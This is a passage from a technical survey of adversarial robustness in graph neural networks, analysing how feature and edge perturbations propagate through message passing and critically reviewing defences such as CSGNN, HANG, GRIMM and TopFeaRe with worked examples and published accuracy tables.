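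*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) applied this idea to networks that classify photographs of food. For 32 images, Kent computed tiny perturbations that changed the output of ResNet18, an 18-layer network, as much as possible. The difference between clean and perturbed hidden states grew about 747-fold from input to output, which gives $\lambda = \ln(747)/18 \approx 0.37$ per layer. The growth factor stayed about the same when the size of the perturbation varied a thousandfold.

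The factor of 747 depends on how one measures distance. Kent used the typical change per entry to make layers of different sizes comparable, but an image has far more entries than the 101 class scores at the output. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the usual ResNet input, the Euclidean length of the difference grows only about 19-fold. The growth rate also depends on the architecture, so an exponent fitted to one network doesn't predict the drift in a deeper one. ResNet152 has more than eight times as many layers as ResNet18, and an exponent of 0.37 would give it a growth factor of about $10^{24}$. Kent measured 847, compared with an average of 781 for ResNet18.

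In the four-node graph with plain averaging, the combined length of all four drifts falls from 1 to 0.56 and then to 0.44, an exponent of −0.42. If each weight matrix doubled the length of every vector, the exponent would be 0.28. An exponent can't describe the victim alone, because in an indirect attack the difference at $v$ goes from zero to 0.25 after one layer, and no growth rate can produce that change. For a GCN with two layers, the exponent only combines the effects of aggregation and weights into one number. The dynamical view is more useful when a network applies the same update many times.

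### A fixed point that moves with the input

The simplest such network repeats

$$h(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\, M\, h(t) + \alpha\, x ,$$

where $h(t)$ holds the vectors of all nodes after round $t$, $M$ is the averaging matrix, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Each round averages over neighbours and then mixes in a share $\alpha$ of the original features. APPNP, one of the networks compared with AirGNN, uses this update with the GCN's coefficients and with $x$ replaced by the output of a small neural network.

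Suppose two runs use the same $x$ but start from different states. Averaging can't increase the largest difference between them, so each round multiplies that difference by at most $1-\alpha$. The update is therefore a strict contraction, and every starting state leads to the same fixed point. Setting $h(t+1) = h(t) = h^*$ gives

$$h^* = \alpha\,\big(I - (1-\alpha)M\big)^{-1} x .$$

If the attacker changes $x$ to $x + \delta$, the fixed point moves by

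$$\Delta^* = \alpha\,\big(I - (1-\alpha)M\big)^{-1}\delta \;=\; \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\alpha)^k M^k\, \delta .$$

The contraction erases differences in the starting state, but a difference in $x$ persists because $x$ enters again in every round. The sum on the right averages the influence weights for walks of every length, with less weight on longer walks. So in this linear network, following the path of hidden states to its end gives the same answer as adding up influence weights.

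If the attacker raises one feature of $a$ by 1 in the four-node graph, the fixed point shifts by these amounts:

| $\alpha$ | $a$ | $v$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.314 | 0.161 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.108 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

As before, let $a$ and $v$ contain the first word and $b$ and $c$ the second, with one class per word. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the scores of $v$ converge to 0.556 for the first class and 0.444 for the second. Adding the second word to $a$ raises the second score to 0.605, so the new fixed point lies in the target region. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the clean scores are 0.757 and 0.243, and the same edit raises the second score only to 0.351. As with other residual connections, a large $\alpha$ protects $v$ from changes to its neighbours but makes a direct attack easier, because the weight of $v$'s own features in its final state rises from 0.395 at $\alpha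 = 0.1$ to 0.649 at $\alpha = 0.5$.

Without the last term, the network repeats $h(t+1) = (1-\alpha) M h(t)$ from $h(0) = x$. After $t$ rounds, the drift is $(1-\alpha)^t M^t \delta$ and the clean representation is $(1-\alpha)^t M^t x$. Both go to zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the shrinking factor $(1-\alpha)^t$ is about 0.005 after 50 rounds. Like smaller weight matrices, this factor shrinks drift and margins alike, so the same attacks succeed. Because the update is a strict contraction with no fresh input, every node's representation approaches zero whatever its features were, which erases both the attack and the information needed for classification.

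### Contractive layers

A network can avoid this collapse by requiring only that differences never grow. Eliasof, Murari and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Graph Neural Networks*, built a network on this principle, called CSGNN. With $F$ for the matrix of all node vectors, each layer computes

$$F^{(k)} = F^{(k-1)} - s\, G^{\top} \sigma\big(G F^{(k-1)} W\big) W^{\top} K .$$

The operator $G$ takes differences between linked nodes, and $G^{\top}$ sums the results at each node. $W$ and $K$ are learned matrices, and $K$ is symmetric. $\sigma$ is a LeakyReLU, and $s$ is a step size. The layer moves linked nodes toward each other, much as heat flows from warm places to cold. A second set of learned updates changes the graph's edges from layer to layer.

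Too large a step overshoots and can make the drifts grow. In an example with two linked nodes, one feature each, no LeakyReLU, and $W$ and $K$ set to 1, an attacker who changes the second node by 1 creates drifts of 0 and 1. With a step size of $s = 0.25$, they become 0.25 and 0.75, and their combined length falls from 1 to 0.79. With $s = 1.5$, they become 1.5 and −0.5, and the length grows to 1.58. Eliasof and colleagues prove that, for some choices of $W$ and $K$ and a small enough step, no feature perturbation grows in a layer as long as the edges stay the same.

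This guarantee doesn't cover the linear layer before the contractive part of the network or the classifier after it, and either could enlarge a difference. One version with this guarantee fixes $K$ as the identity matrix and learns $W$, and it improved on several baselines. The best results came from fixing $W$ and learning $K$ instead. For that version, Eliasof and colleagues rely on a weaker property, that a quantity they call energy doesn't rise along a path. This doesn't limit the distance between two paths.

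Most of the tests changed only edges. One used Metattack, a poisoning attack that works out how changes to the graph would affect training and picks the most damaging ones. With a quarter of Cora's edges changed, CSGNN had 74.5 percent accuracy and a GCN 47.5 percent. Without an attack, the two were almost equal, at 84.1 and 83.5 percent. In another test, Nettack changed both words and edges around well-connected papers in Cora and Citeseer. CSGNN was more accurate than a GCN and two defended networks, but because words and edges were changed together, it is unclear how much of the advantage came from resisting the changed words.

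### Stable paths that end in the wrong class

Shrinking every difference isn't enough if the margin shrinks faster. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, show this with a system of two numbers that evolve in continuous time:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -5\,x_2 .$$

The system is Lyapunov stable, so any path that starts close enough to the equilibrium at zero stays close to it. Suppose a classifier chooses class 1 if $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$ and class 2 otherwise. A clean point starts at (0, 1) and a perturbed one at (0.01, 1), both in class 1. At time 2, the clean point is at (0, 0.000045) and the perturbed one is at (0.00135, 0.000045), which is in class 2. The distance between the points has shrunk by a factor of about 7, but the clean point's margin, $x_2 - x_1$, has shrunk by a factor of 22,000.

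Zhao and colleagues conclude that a small perturbation eventually fools any linear classifier in this system, which is slightly too strong because a classifier that used only $x_2$ would be safe. But they are right that if a network has only one equilibrium and pulls all nodes toward it, stability also brings the classes together. They prove that this can happen under certain settings in GRAND, a network modelled on heat diffusion.

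Their alternative, HANG, borrows from Hamiltonian mechanics, the branch of physics that describes systems such as springs and pendulums by their total energy. Each node has a position vector $q$, computed from its features, and a momentum vector $p$, which starts out equal to $q$. A small neural network computes an energy $H$ for the whole graph, and the vectors then evolve by

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} .$$

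$H$ stays constant along any exact solution, so the nodes can't all lose their energy and settle at one point. A second version, HANG-quad, uses an energy function meant to add Lyapunov stability at several equilibria.

Two paths can move far apart even if each conserves energy. An ideal double pendulum, for example, conserves energy but is chaotic. The network in the experiments also follows the equations only approximately, in three steps of size 1. For the simple energy function $H = (q^2 + p^2)/2$, Euler's method, which the experiments use, doubles the energy at each step, so three steps multiply it by eight. The error for a learned energy function depends on the function's shape, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network in the experiments conserves energy.

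HANG nevertheless did very well in the tests. Zhao and colleagues mostly used injection attacks, in which the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their features. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora after an attack that added up to 60 nodes at random places and optimised their features by gradient steps. The attacker computed these features using either a substitute network or the network under attack.

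| Network | No attack | Features from a substitute | Features from the network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 88.3 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| GRAND | 87.5 | 39.7 | 36.0 |
| HANG | 87.1 | 78.4 | 67.7 |
| HANG-quad | 79.7 | 79.1 | 78.0 |

GRAND did little better than a GCN, despite its stability theorem. HANG-quad lost almost no accuracy under the attack, though it was about 7 points less accurate than HANG on clean data. Its advantage disappeared when the attacker could add more nodes and edges. When the attacker used a substitute network to design up to 200 new nodes, HANG-quad's accuracy fell to 29.6 percent, while HANG's was 66.0 percent. Zhao and colleagues infer that combining energy conservation with Lyapunov stability helps only against small perturbations. This fits the definition of Lyapunov stability, which applies only to paths that start near an equilibrium.

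In these attacks, as in feature perturbations, the attacker optimises the features of the nodes it controls. The attacks also add edges, which carry new messages, so HANG's lead may be larger or smaller when the attacker can only edit existing nodes.

### Paths with a memory

In the designs so far, the rate of change depends only on the current state. *Coupling Graph Neural Networks with Fractional Order Continuous Dynamics* (2024) studies FROND, a family of networks in which the rate also depends on earlier states. The order $\beta$, a number up to 1, controls this memory, and $\beta = 1$ gives an ordinary differential equation. The paper derives limits on how far perturbed features or edges can move the output and concludes that a smaller $\beta$ makes the network more robust.

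The standard limit for equations of this type suggests that the conclusion needs conditions. If the rule for the rate of change has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

$$\|\Delta(t)\| \le E_\beta\big(L\,t^{\beta}\big)\, \|\delta\|, \qquad E_\beta(z) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{z^k}{\Gamma(\beta k + 1)} .$$

The Mittag-Leffler function $E_\beta$ equals the exponential function when $\beta = 1$, and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. With $L = 0.5$ and $t = 9$, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the limit from 90 to 19 times the perturbation. With $L = 2$ and $t = 1$, the same change raises it from 7.4 to 109 times the perturbation. A smaller order $\beta$ lowers the limit only for some combinations of $L$ and running time $t$. Like the products of weight norms, this limit is an upper bound on the drift, not an estimate of it.

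### Training epochs as time steps

The strongest claim that an attack redirects a path toward the attacker's class is about training. In *GRIMM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) record the vector $z_i^{(t)}$ that a chosen layer produces for node $i$ in each epoch $t$, which gives the training trajectory $z_i^{(0)}, z_i^{(1)}, z_i^{(2)}, \ldots$ According to their theorem, the trajectories of successfully attacked nodes always differ recognisably from those of other nodes. Their defence, also called GRIMM, uses this difference to find and repair changed edges during training.

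The idea came from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues poisoned Cora with Metattack, trained a four-layer GCN on the result, and attached a fixed decoder to the second-to-last layer to reduce each node's vector to a single number. They plotted this number over the training epochs for attacked nodes, which the network misclassified, and for correctly classified nodes. The two groups followed visibly different patterns.

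This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of being hard to classify. In the tests of CSGNN, a GCN also misclassified about one in six papers on the clean Cora graph, and those papers may have unusual trajectories too. Separating the two effects would require comparing attacked nodes with nodes that the network misclassifies without any attack.

Lemma 4 of the proof describes the path of a poisoned node in three phases. The node first moves toward its true class, then deviates, and finally converges to the class the attacker wants. In formal terms, with $\tau(t)$ for the node's position at epoch $t$, the proof writes

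$$\tau(t+1) = \mathcal{M}\big(\tau(t);\, N(v)\big) + \begin{cases} \epsilon_t & \text{for } t < T, \\ \delta_t & \text{for } T \le t < T + m, \\ \zeta_t & \text{for } t \ge T + m, \end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ stands for the network and the added terms for the attack. The proof describes $\epsilon_t$ as negligible, $\delta_t$ as a growing influence, and $\zeta_t$ as full convergence toward the attacker's class.

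### Problems with the proof

The last phase assumes the lemma's conclusion. Any sequence of positions satisfies an equation of this kind, because one can always define the added term as the gap between the network's output and the next position. To show that an attack leads to the attacker's class, the proof would have to derive $\zeta_t$ from the attacker's changes. It would also have to explain the delay, because Metattack finishes changing the graph before the first epoch.

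The equation doesn't describe training either, because it computes each position by feeding the previous one back into the network, as in the fixed-point example. During training, every epoch starts from the original features, and the weights change.

The three lemmas leading up to Lemma 4 also have gaps. According to Lemma 1, a connected region of outputs comes from a connected region of inputs. Its proof relies on the inference that inputs converge whenever their outputs do. This fails for a ReLU, which turns the inputs −1, −5, −1, −5, … into a constant 0, so the outputs converge but the inputs don't. According to Lemma 2, each layer has one fixed target throughout training. This relies on the assumption that the weights settle because their updates shrink, but the sums 1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, … grow without limit even though each step is smaller than the last. According to Lemma 3,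 a node that approaches one class must move away from all the others. But on a line with classes centred at 0 and 1, a node that moves from 5 to 3 approaches both.

The remaining lemmas are meant to show that the two kinds of trajectory can be told apart. Lemma 5 uses the central limit theorem to conclude that the mean squared distance between two clean trajectories follows a normal distribution. To apply the theorem, the proof treats the distances at different epochs as independent, but they aren't, because each position is the previous one plus a small training step and, by the paper's own assumption, the angle between consecutive steps is limited.

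Lemma 6 then gives a lower limit for the difference between the distributions with and without an attack:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \ge \frac{6\,q^4}{n\,(1 - C^2)} .$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The number of epochs is $n$, the attacked trajectory diverges in $q$ of them, and $C$ measures how straight the trajectories are. The proof gets this result by adding an extra distance of $q\eta^2$ to the attacked trajectories, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so it again assumes a difference instead of deriving one. Lemma 7 lets $C$ approach 1, which makes the limit infinite. The justification is a theorem about which functions graph neural networks can represent, but a network that can represent a function needn't learn it along a straight path.

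The three-phase path may well occur in some attacks, but the proof doesn't establish it, and the plot of attacked and unattacked nodes doesn't measure how close the trajectories come to the true class or the attacker's class.

### What GRIMM detects

GRIMM's detector doesn't depend on the proof being correct. It uses a method from research on artificial immune systems. A generator produces many artificial trajectories, and GRIMM discards those that resemble trajectories from a part of the graph known to be clean. The rest serve as detectors. GRIMM also computes a trajectory for every edge from the messages that pass along it, and deletes an edge if its trajectory comes close to the detectors. If a node's trajectory looks abnormal but those of all its edges look normal, GRIMM treats this as a sign that the attacker removed an edge, and tests replacements. After a repair, it resets the weights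 to those of an earlier epoch.

Before comparing trajectories, GRIMM moves them to the same starting point, rotates them so that they end in the same direction, and rescales them. This removes information about which class a node ends in. The detector responds to the shape of a trajectory, such as its bends and fluctuations, so its success can't show that poisoned nodes converge to the attacker's class.

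The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora after Metattack perturbed 20 percent of the edges. The middle column is for GRIMM when a randomly chosen tenth of the graph was known to be clean, and the last column is for GRIMM when it learned clean trajectories from a separate graph.

| Network | Unprotected | GRIMM, clean tenth | GRIMM, separate graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.0 | 73.5 | 71.0 |
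| GAT | 59.1 | 73.8 | 65.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 63.9 | 79.5 | 75.4 |

GRIMM recovered a large part of the lost accuracy and added only 7 percent to the GCN's training time on Cora. But deleting edges between papers that share few words, a much simpler defence that does not use trajectories, did about as well for the GCN, with 73.2 percent accuracy. On PubMed, that filter and three other defences beat the GCN with GRIMM, which reached 75.1 percent. The trajectories seem to add more on Polblogs, a network of political blogs without node features. There, GRIMM raised the GCN's accuracy from 52.3 to 82.1 percent, while the best other defence reached 76.0 percent.

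All of these attacks changed edges. Liu and colleagues prioritized them because they consider them more destructive than feature attacks. Feature poisoning may also leave traces in training trajectories, but GRIMM's repairs wouldn't undo it. Cutting the edge to an edited neighbour could protect a victim from an indirect attack, but it would also remove a genuine link. Changing edges wouldn't restore the victim's own words if the attacker had edited them.

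### An equilibrium for the whole graph

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TopFeaRe*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference, use time in another sense. Time passes as the attacker makes more and more changes to the graph, and the state consists of two numbers for the entire graph. One, $r$, summarises how well connected the nodes are, and the other, $q$, weights the same information by how much linked nodes differ in their features. The two evolve by

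$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -m\,r + \frac{\gamma_r\, q}{1 + \gamma_r\, q}, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -f\,q + \frac{\gamma_q\, r}{1 + \gamma_q\, r} ,$$

where $m$ is the average connectedness, $f$ is the average feature difference, and $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_q$ measure how strongly the two numbers affect each other. Fan and colleagues look for a stable equilibrium, a state to which the graph would return after a disturbance, and regard it as the limit of what the graph can withstand.

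Setting both rates to zero gives an equilibrium other than zero at

$$r^* = \frac{\gamma_r \gamma_q - m f}{m\, \gamma_q\, (f + \gamma_r)} ,$$

which is positive only if $\gamma_r \gamma_q$ exceeds $m f$. The formula in *TopFeaRe* has the opposite sign for $f$. It doesn't solve the equations above, and the matching formula for $q$ gives a negative value whenever all four parameters are positive.

Fan and colleagues take the fractions in their equations from the Michaelis–Menten equation, which describes the speed of enzyme reactions, rather than from an analysis of attacks or message passing. They note that other functions with a stable equilibrium would also work. They compute both numbers from the edges and features, without running a neural network. The equilibrium therefore describes a summary of the graph and doesn't predict where any node's hidden representation goes.

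The defence ranks edges by how similar their two nodes are in features and neighbours, and removes the least similar first. It restores an edge if removing it weakens the measured connection strength of its nodes. On Cora ML, with Metattack at a rate of 25 percent, a GCN trained on the repaired graph had 79.2 percent accuracy, compared with 62.8 and 59.2 percent for two older ways of cleaning the graph. The same repair raised HANG's accuracy on Citeseer from 66.8 to 70.9 percent, so that older design had left some of the damage in place. Like GRIMM, the repair changes only edges and does not undo an attacker's edits to features.

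## Do distance and depth weaken a perturbation?

A defence that repairs only the edges leaves edited features in place, but message passing may weaken an edit before it reaches the victim, since averaging should dilute a change that starts several steps away. Liang and colleagues warn that message passing can instead spread and amplify a local perturbation. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026), a survey of methods that change a graph's edges to improve information flow, states that graph structure controls how strongly aggregation amplifies perturbations from layer to layer. Each extra layer also lets more nodes influence the victim, and the attacker could control any of them.

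Much of the disagreement comes from confusing distance (the number of steps between attacker and victim) with depth (the number of layers). Within a given network, a distant node usually has less influence than a near one, but adding layers can increase a distant node's influence.

### Influence as layers are added

The four-node graph shows both effects. With plain averaging and weight matrices that leave vectors unchanged, raising one feature of $a$ by 1 produces these drifts:

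| Layers | At $v$ (one step away) | At $b$ (two steps away) | Sum over all four nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.083 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.669 |
| Limit | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |

Extra layers weaken the edit's effect at $v$ but strengthen it at $b$, and both values approach 1/6. The influence weights are the probabilities that a random walk starting at the victim ends at each node. As the walk gets longer, its starting point matters less, and each probability approaches that node's share of the total degree, counting every node's link to itself. The shares are 2/12 for $a$, 4/12 for $v$, and 3/12 each for $b$ and $c$.

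In a large graph these shares are tiny. If two linked papers in Cora have four links each, no shared neighbours and similar surroundings, each has an influence of about 8 percent on the other after two layers. With many more layers, that influence would approach about 0.04 percent, ignoring that some parts of Cora are disconnected.

How fast influence approaches the limit depends on the victim's surroundings. Xu and colleagues point out that in a densely interlinked region, a random walk spreads almost evenly after a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the region's size, while in a tree-like region it spreads much more slowly. In their example from the Google Plus social network, a walk from the core soon covered almost the whole graph. A walk from the tree-like fringe stayed among a few nodes until it reached the core after five steps, then spread quickly. Adding one layer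 can therefore expose one victim to thousands of new attackers and another to hardly any.

The last column of the table helps explain claims of amplification. Liang and colleagues study predictions for whole graphs, which combine the representations of all nodes. Dilution matters less for these predictions, because more nodes drift as the drift at each one shrinks. In the limit, an edit to the well-connected node $v$ produces a total drift of 1.33, more than the original change of 1. For a single victim node, any such growth must come from the weight matrices or from a different aggregation rule.

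### Over-squashing: why distant nodes have little influence

The number of nodes within reach often grows exponentially with each layer, but the vector that must hold their information keeps a fixed size. A distant node may then have almost no effect on the result, a problem called over-squashing. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, measured it by the derivative of one node's representation with respect to another node's features. For a node $i$ exactly $L$ steps from $j$, and for features that are single numbers, they prove that

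$$\left|\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i}\right| \le (\alpha\beta)^L\, [\hat M^L]_{ji} .$$

Here $\hat M$ holds the GCN's aggregation coefficients, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ bound the derivatives of the functions that update nodes and compute messages. The graph enters only through $\hat M^L$, as in the linear network.

In a binary tree, only one shortest walk joins two nodes. Each intermediate node on that walk has three neighbours and a self-link, so each extra step divides the influence by 4. (Topping and colleagues give a factor of 3, which leaves out the self-link.) If the depth always equals the distance, moving an attacker from one step away to four cuts its influence 64-fold. But the number of nodes at a given distance doubles with each step, so their combined influence only halves. Distance therefore protects strongly against a single attacker node, but only weakly against an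 attacker who controls a fixed fraction of the graph.

Topping and colleagues trace bottlenecks to edges with strongly negative curvature. Their curvature is high for an edge whose ends share neighbours and low for an edge that acts as a bridge. If the ends have $n_i$ and $n_j$ neighbours, and no triangle or four-edge loop runs through the edge, the curvature is

$$\frac{2}{n_i} + \frac{2}{n_j} - 2 ,$$

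provided that both ends have more than one neighbour. For two hubs with 100 neighbours each, this gives −1.96, close to the minimum of −2. The theorem then guarantees that a hub's average influence on a group of nodes beyond the other hub is below 0.45 after two layers, if $\alpha\beta$ is 1. The actual influence is about 0.0007 if those nodes have no other links. So the theorem finds the right edges, but its limit is far too loose to predict a drift.

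Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, separate the effect of the model from that of the graph. For networks that combine a node's own vector with a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors, they prove

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i}\right\|_1 \le (c\,w\,p)^L\, [S^L]_{ji} ,$$

where $c$ is the Lipschitz constant of the nonlinearity, $w$ the largest entry in the weight matrices, $p$ the width of the layers, and $S$ the matrix that mixes nodes. When the depth is close to the distance, a second bound shrinks exponentially with distance if few walks join the two nodes and $2cwp$ is smaller than the lowest degree in the graph. Wider layers or larger weights can compensate, but they raise sensitivity everywhere. For robustness this is a poor bargain: a network that responds more to useful evidence far away may also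 respond more to an attacker next door.

Two attackers at the same distance from the target can have very different influence. Di Giovanni and colleagues trained networks to carry a label from one node to another across three kinds of artificial graph. When the nodes are ten steps apart, the graph factor is 0.026 on a ring with extra cross-links, 0.002 on a plain ring, and 0.00014 on a path attached to a densely linked cluster. GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN all performed best on the cross-linked ring and worst on the path with the cluster.

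Effective resistance describes such differences better than distance does. It is the electrical resistance between two nodes when each edge is a one-ohm resistor. In the four-node graph it is 1 between $a$ and $v$ but only 2/3 between $b$ and $v$, because current can also flow through $c$. Node $b$ also influences $v$ more than $a$ does after two layers of averaging. *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance* (2023) derives a bound that allows more influence between nodes with lower resistance between them. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove a related result for the expected behaviour of ReLU networks, again assuming that all paths through the network are equally likely to be active. They add up, over all layers, how much more a node responds to its own earlier states than to another node's. This total grows with the resistance between the two nodes, and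 extra layers don't remove it.

Most of these theorems are of little use for the two-layer networks that researchers usually attack. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) notes that the earlier results on exponential decay assume long distances or many layers, so they don't predict such decay after two rounds of message passing. With two layers, counting the walks directly is easier.

*Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (Saber and Salehi-Abari, 2025) measures over-squashing on real graphs by counting walks in a linear network. It checks whether one node's share of the total influence on another falls as the network gets deeper, starting at a depth that lets every node reach every other. On Cora, this meant going from 19 to 37 layers. The share fell for only 1.5 percent of node pairs on Cora and 0.2 percent on CiteSeer. These low figures don't mean that distant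 nodes have much influence, because a distant node's influence starts at zero and usually rises with depth, as it does for $a$ and $b$. A test for decline will therefore miss most pairs whose influence is small but growing.

### Over-smoothing: why depth doesn't simply favour the defender

Even if a neighbour's influence falls with depth, a deeper network may not be safer, because averaging also removes the differences between nodes that the classifier needs. This effect is called over-smoothing. Let $a$ and $v$ again contain the first word and $b$ and $c$ the second, with one class per word. The attacker adds some amount of the second word to $a$.

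| Layers | Clean margin of $v$ | Influence of $a$ on $v$ | Smallest edit that changes $v$'s class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.188 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.175 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.168 | 0.013 |

Between two and eight layers, $a$'s influence falls by 11 percent and the margin falls by 97 percent, so the attack becomes about 35 times easier even though the drift is smaller. As the number of layers grows, the two classes approach a tie at every node, because the nodes with each word happen to hold half of the total degree. If the shares were unequal, every node would end up in the class with the larger share.

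Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, prove a similar result for GCNs with ReLUs. They consider the set of representations in which nodes in the same connected part of the graph differ only by a factor that depends on their degree. If $D_k$ is the distance from this set after $k$ layers, then

$$D_k \le (s\lambda)^k\, D_0 ,$$

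where $s$ is the largest spectral norm of the weight matrices and $\lambda$ is a number below 1 that depends on the graph. If $s\lambda$ is below 1, the differences that could separate the classes vanish exponentially. In the four-node graph $\lambda$ is 0.564, so this happens whenever $s$ is below 1.77. With weight norms of 3, the product is 1.69 and the theorem guarantees nothing, though smoothing may still occur. Large, dense random graphs have a small $\lambda$, so even fairly large weights can't prevent the collapse.

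Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra (2023), in *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, define over-smoothing as this exponential convergence of node representations. They stress that preventing it is necessary but not sufficient for a useful deep network. A network could keep its node representations distinct and still classify the nodes badly.

The drift doesn't vanish along with these differences, because aggregation leaves one pattern unchanged. With the standard GCN coefficients, each node's value in this pattern is proportional to $\sqrt{d_i}$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours plus one. Every other component shrinks by at least the factor $\lambda$ in each aggregation. An edit to a single node contains a small amount of the unchanged pattern, which survives at any depth. A deep network without residual connections has to classify $v$ from small deviations around a vector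 that all nodes nearly share. Training can adjust the classifier to the clean shared vector, but an evasion attack moves that vector after training.

Mafi and colleagues show that an attacker who can edit every node should use this pattern. In a linear GCN with one total $\ell_2$ budget, the edit that causes the largest drift across the graph has a length proportional to $\sqrt{d_i}$ at each node, whatever the depth. In tests on ordinary two-layer GCNs, this edit caused more errors than an evenly spread edit in the same feature direction at every budget on Cora, CiteSeer and Cora ML. On PubMed it caused the most errors at small and medium budgets, but at the largest budget an edit uniform across both nodes and features caused more.

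Depth can still help a victim node whose own features the attacker has changed, as it helped the noisy nodes in the experiment that motivated AirGNN. That noise was random, so depth might help less against a deliberate attack.

### One attacker at different distances

In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) tested how much damage an attacker can do by editing one node. They trained a two-layer GCN and attacked each test node separately. In the basic version, they picked the attacker node at random from the nodes within two steps of the victim. For up to 20 rounds, they computed the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the attacker's features and changed those features to increase the loss.

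On Cora and CiteSeer, each round flips the word with the largest gradient. The budget is 1 percent of the vocabulary, which is 14 words on Cora and 37 on CiteSeer, though 20 rounds would allow only 20 flips. PubMed's features are word frequencies, and the attacker can change 25 of them by up to 0.04 each. The fourth graph links Twitter users, whom the network classifies as hateful or not, and the attacker can change 1,000 of 10,000 word frequencies by up to 0.01 each. The appendix gives these limits of 0.04 and 0.01, but the main text gives 0.1 for both PubMed and Twitter.

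The table shows the GCN's accuracy in percent, from the 2022 revision of the paper.

| Attacker node | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| Random, within two steps | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
| Random, not a neighbour | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Chosen by gradient | 64.4 | 37.5 | 68.5 | 53.9 |
| Neighbour with fewest links | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
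| The victim itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 80.1 |

Attacks weaken with distance in these networks. On average over the four graphs, a random attacker within two steps of the victim lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, and one that wasn't a neighbour lowered it by 3.9. On Cora, the loss was 4.0 points from two steps away, 19.3 from the neighbour with the fewest links, and 27.1 from the victim itself. However, these edits were large, since the average Cora paper contains about 19 of the listed words and 14 flips can replace most of its content.

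Several weak attackers can make up for distance. On PubMed, accuracy fell from 74.3 percent with one random attacker to 69.9 percent with two and 59.7 percent with five. Each additional attacker lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 4.4 points, roughly as one would expect if their influence adds up.

Finkelshtein and colleagues repeated the test with other networks, including SGC, which is a GCN without ReLUs between its layers. Their accuracy on Cora was:

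| Network | No attack | Random, within two steps | Random, not a neighbour | Neighbour with fewest links | The victim itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.5 | 71.5 | 76.5 | 61.2 | 53.4 |
| SGC | 79.9 | 70.4 | 75.9 | 55.9 | 45.1 |
| GAT | 78.2 | 67.9 | 72.4 | 59.4 | 55.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 78.7 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.5 | 47.7 |
| GIN | 57.7 | – | 42.1 | 25.9 | 20.4 |

The paper gives 14.9 percent for the missing GIN value. This is probably a misprint, because GIN's accuracy with two random attackers was 32.5 percent.

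The GCN and SGC both lost 4.0 points to attackers two steps away, so removing the ReLUs made no difference at that distance, though SGC lost more than the GCN to nearer attackers. GraphSAGE lost only 2.4 points to non-neighbours but 31.0 when the attacker edited the victim, which fits its separate treatment of a node's own vector. GIN lost 15.6 points to non-neighbours. Its plain sum doesn't dilute a distant edit, but its poor clean accuracy suggests that many of its margins were already small. On PubMed, the GAT's accuracy fell much more steeply than the others' as the allowed change per entry grew.

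### Does average degree explain the differences between graphs?

A node with many neighbours gives each of them less weight, so graphs with a high average degree should be harder to attack. The next table compares average degree with the losses in the single-node test. Because the budgets differ, it also gives the length of the largest allowed edit relative to the length of a typical node's feature vector, which is estimated from the average number and size of the vector's nonzero entries.

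| Graph | Average degree | Relative edit length | Loss, random attacker | Loss, neighbour with fewest links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 2.7 | 1.05 | 20.8 | 34.0 |
| Cora | 3.9 | 0.88 | 9.0 | 19.3 |
| PubMed | 4.5 | 0.71 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| Twitter | 45.6 | 15 | 3.6 | 33.3 |

For random attackers, the loss falls steadily as the average degree rises. But on the three citation graphs, the allowed edit shrinks in the same order, so either degree or edit size could explain the pattern. CiteSeer's lower clean accuracy may also mean smaller margins. Twitter is better evidence for the role of degree because random attackers did the least damage there, even though its relative budget was by far the largest. This comparison is also imperfect, since the Twitter network had only two classes to separate and far more labelled training nodes.

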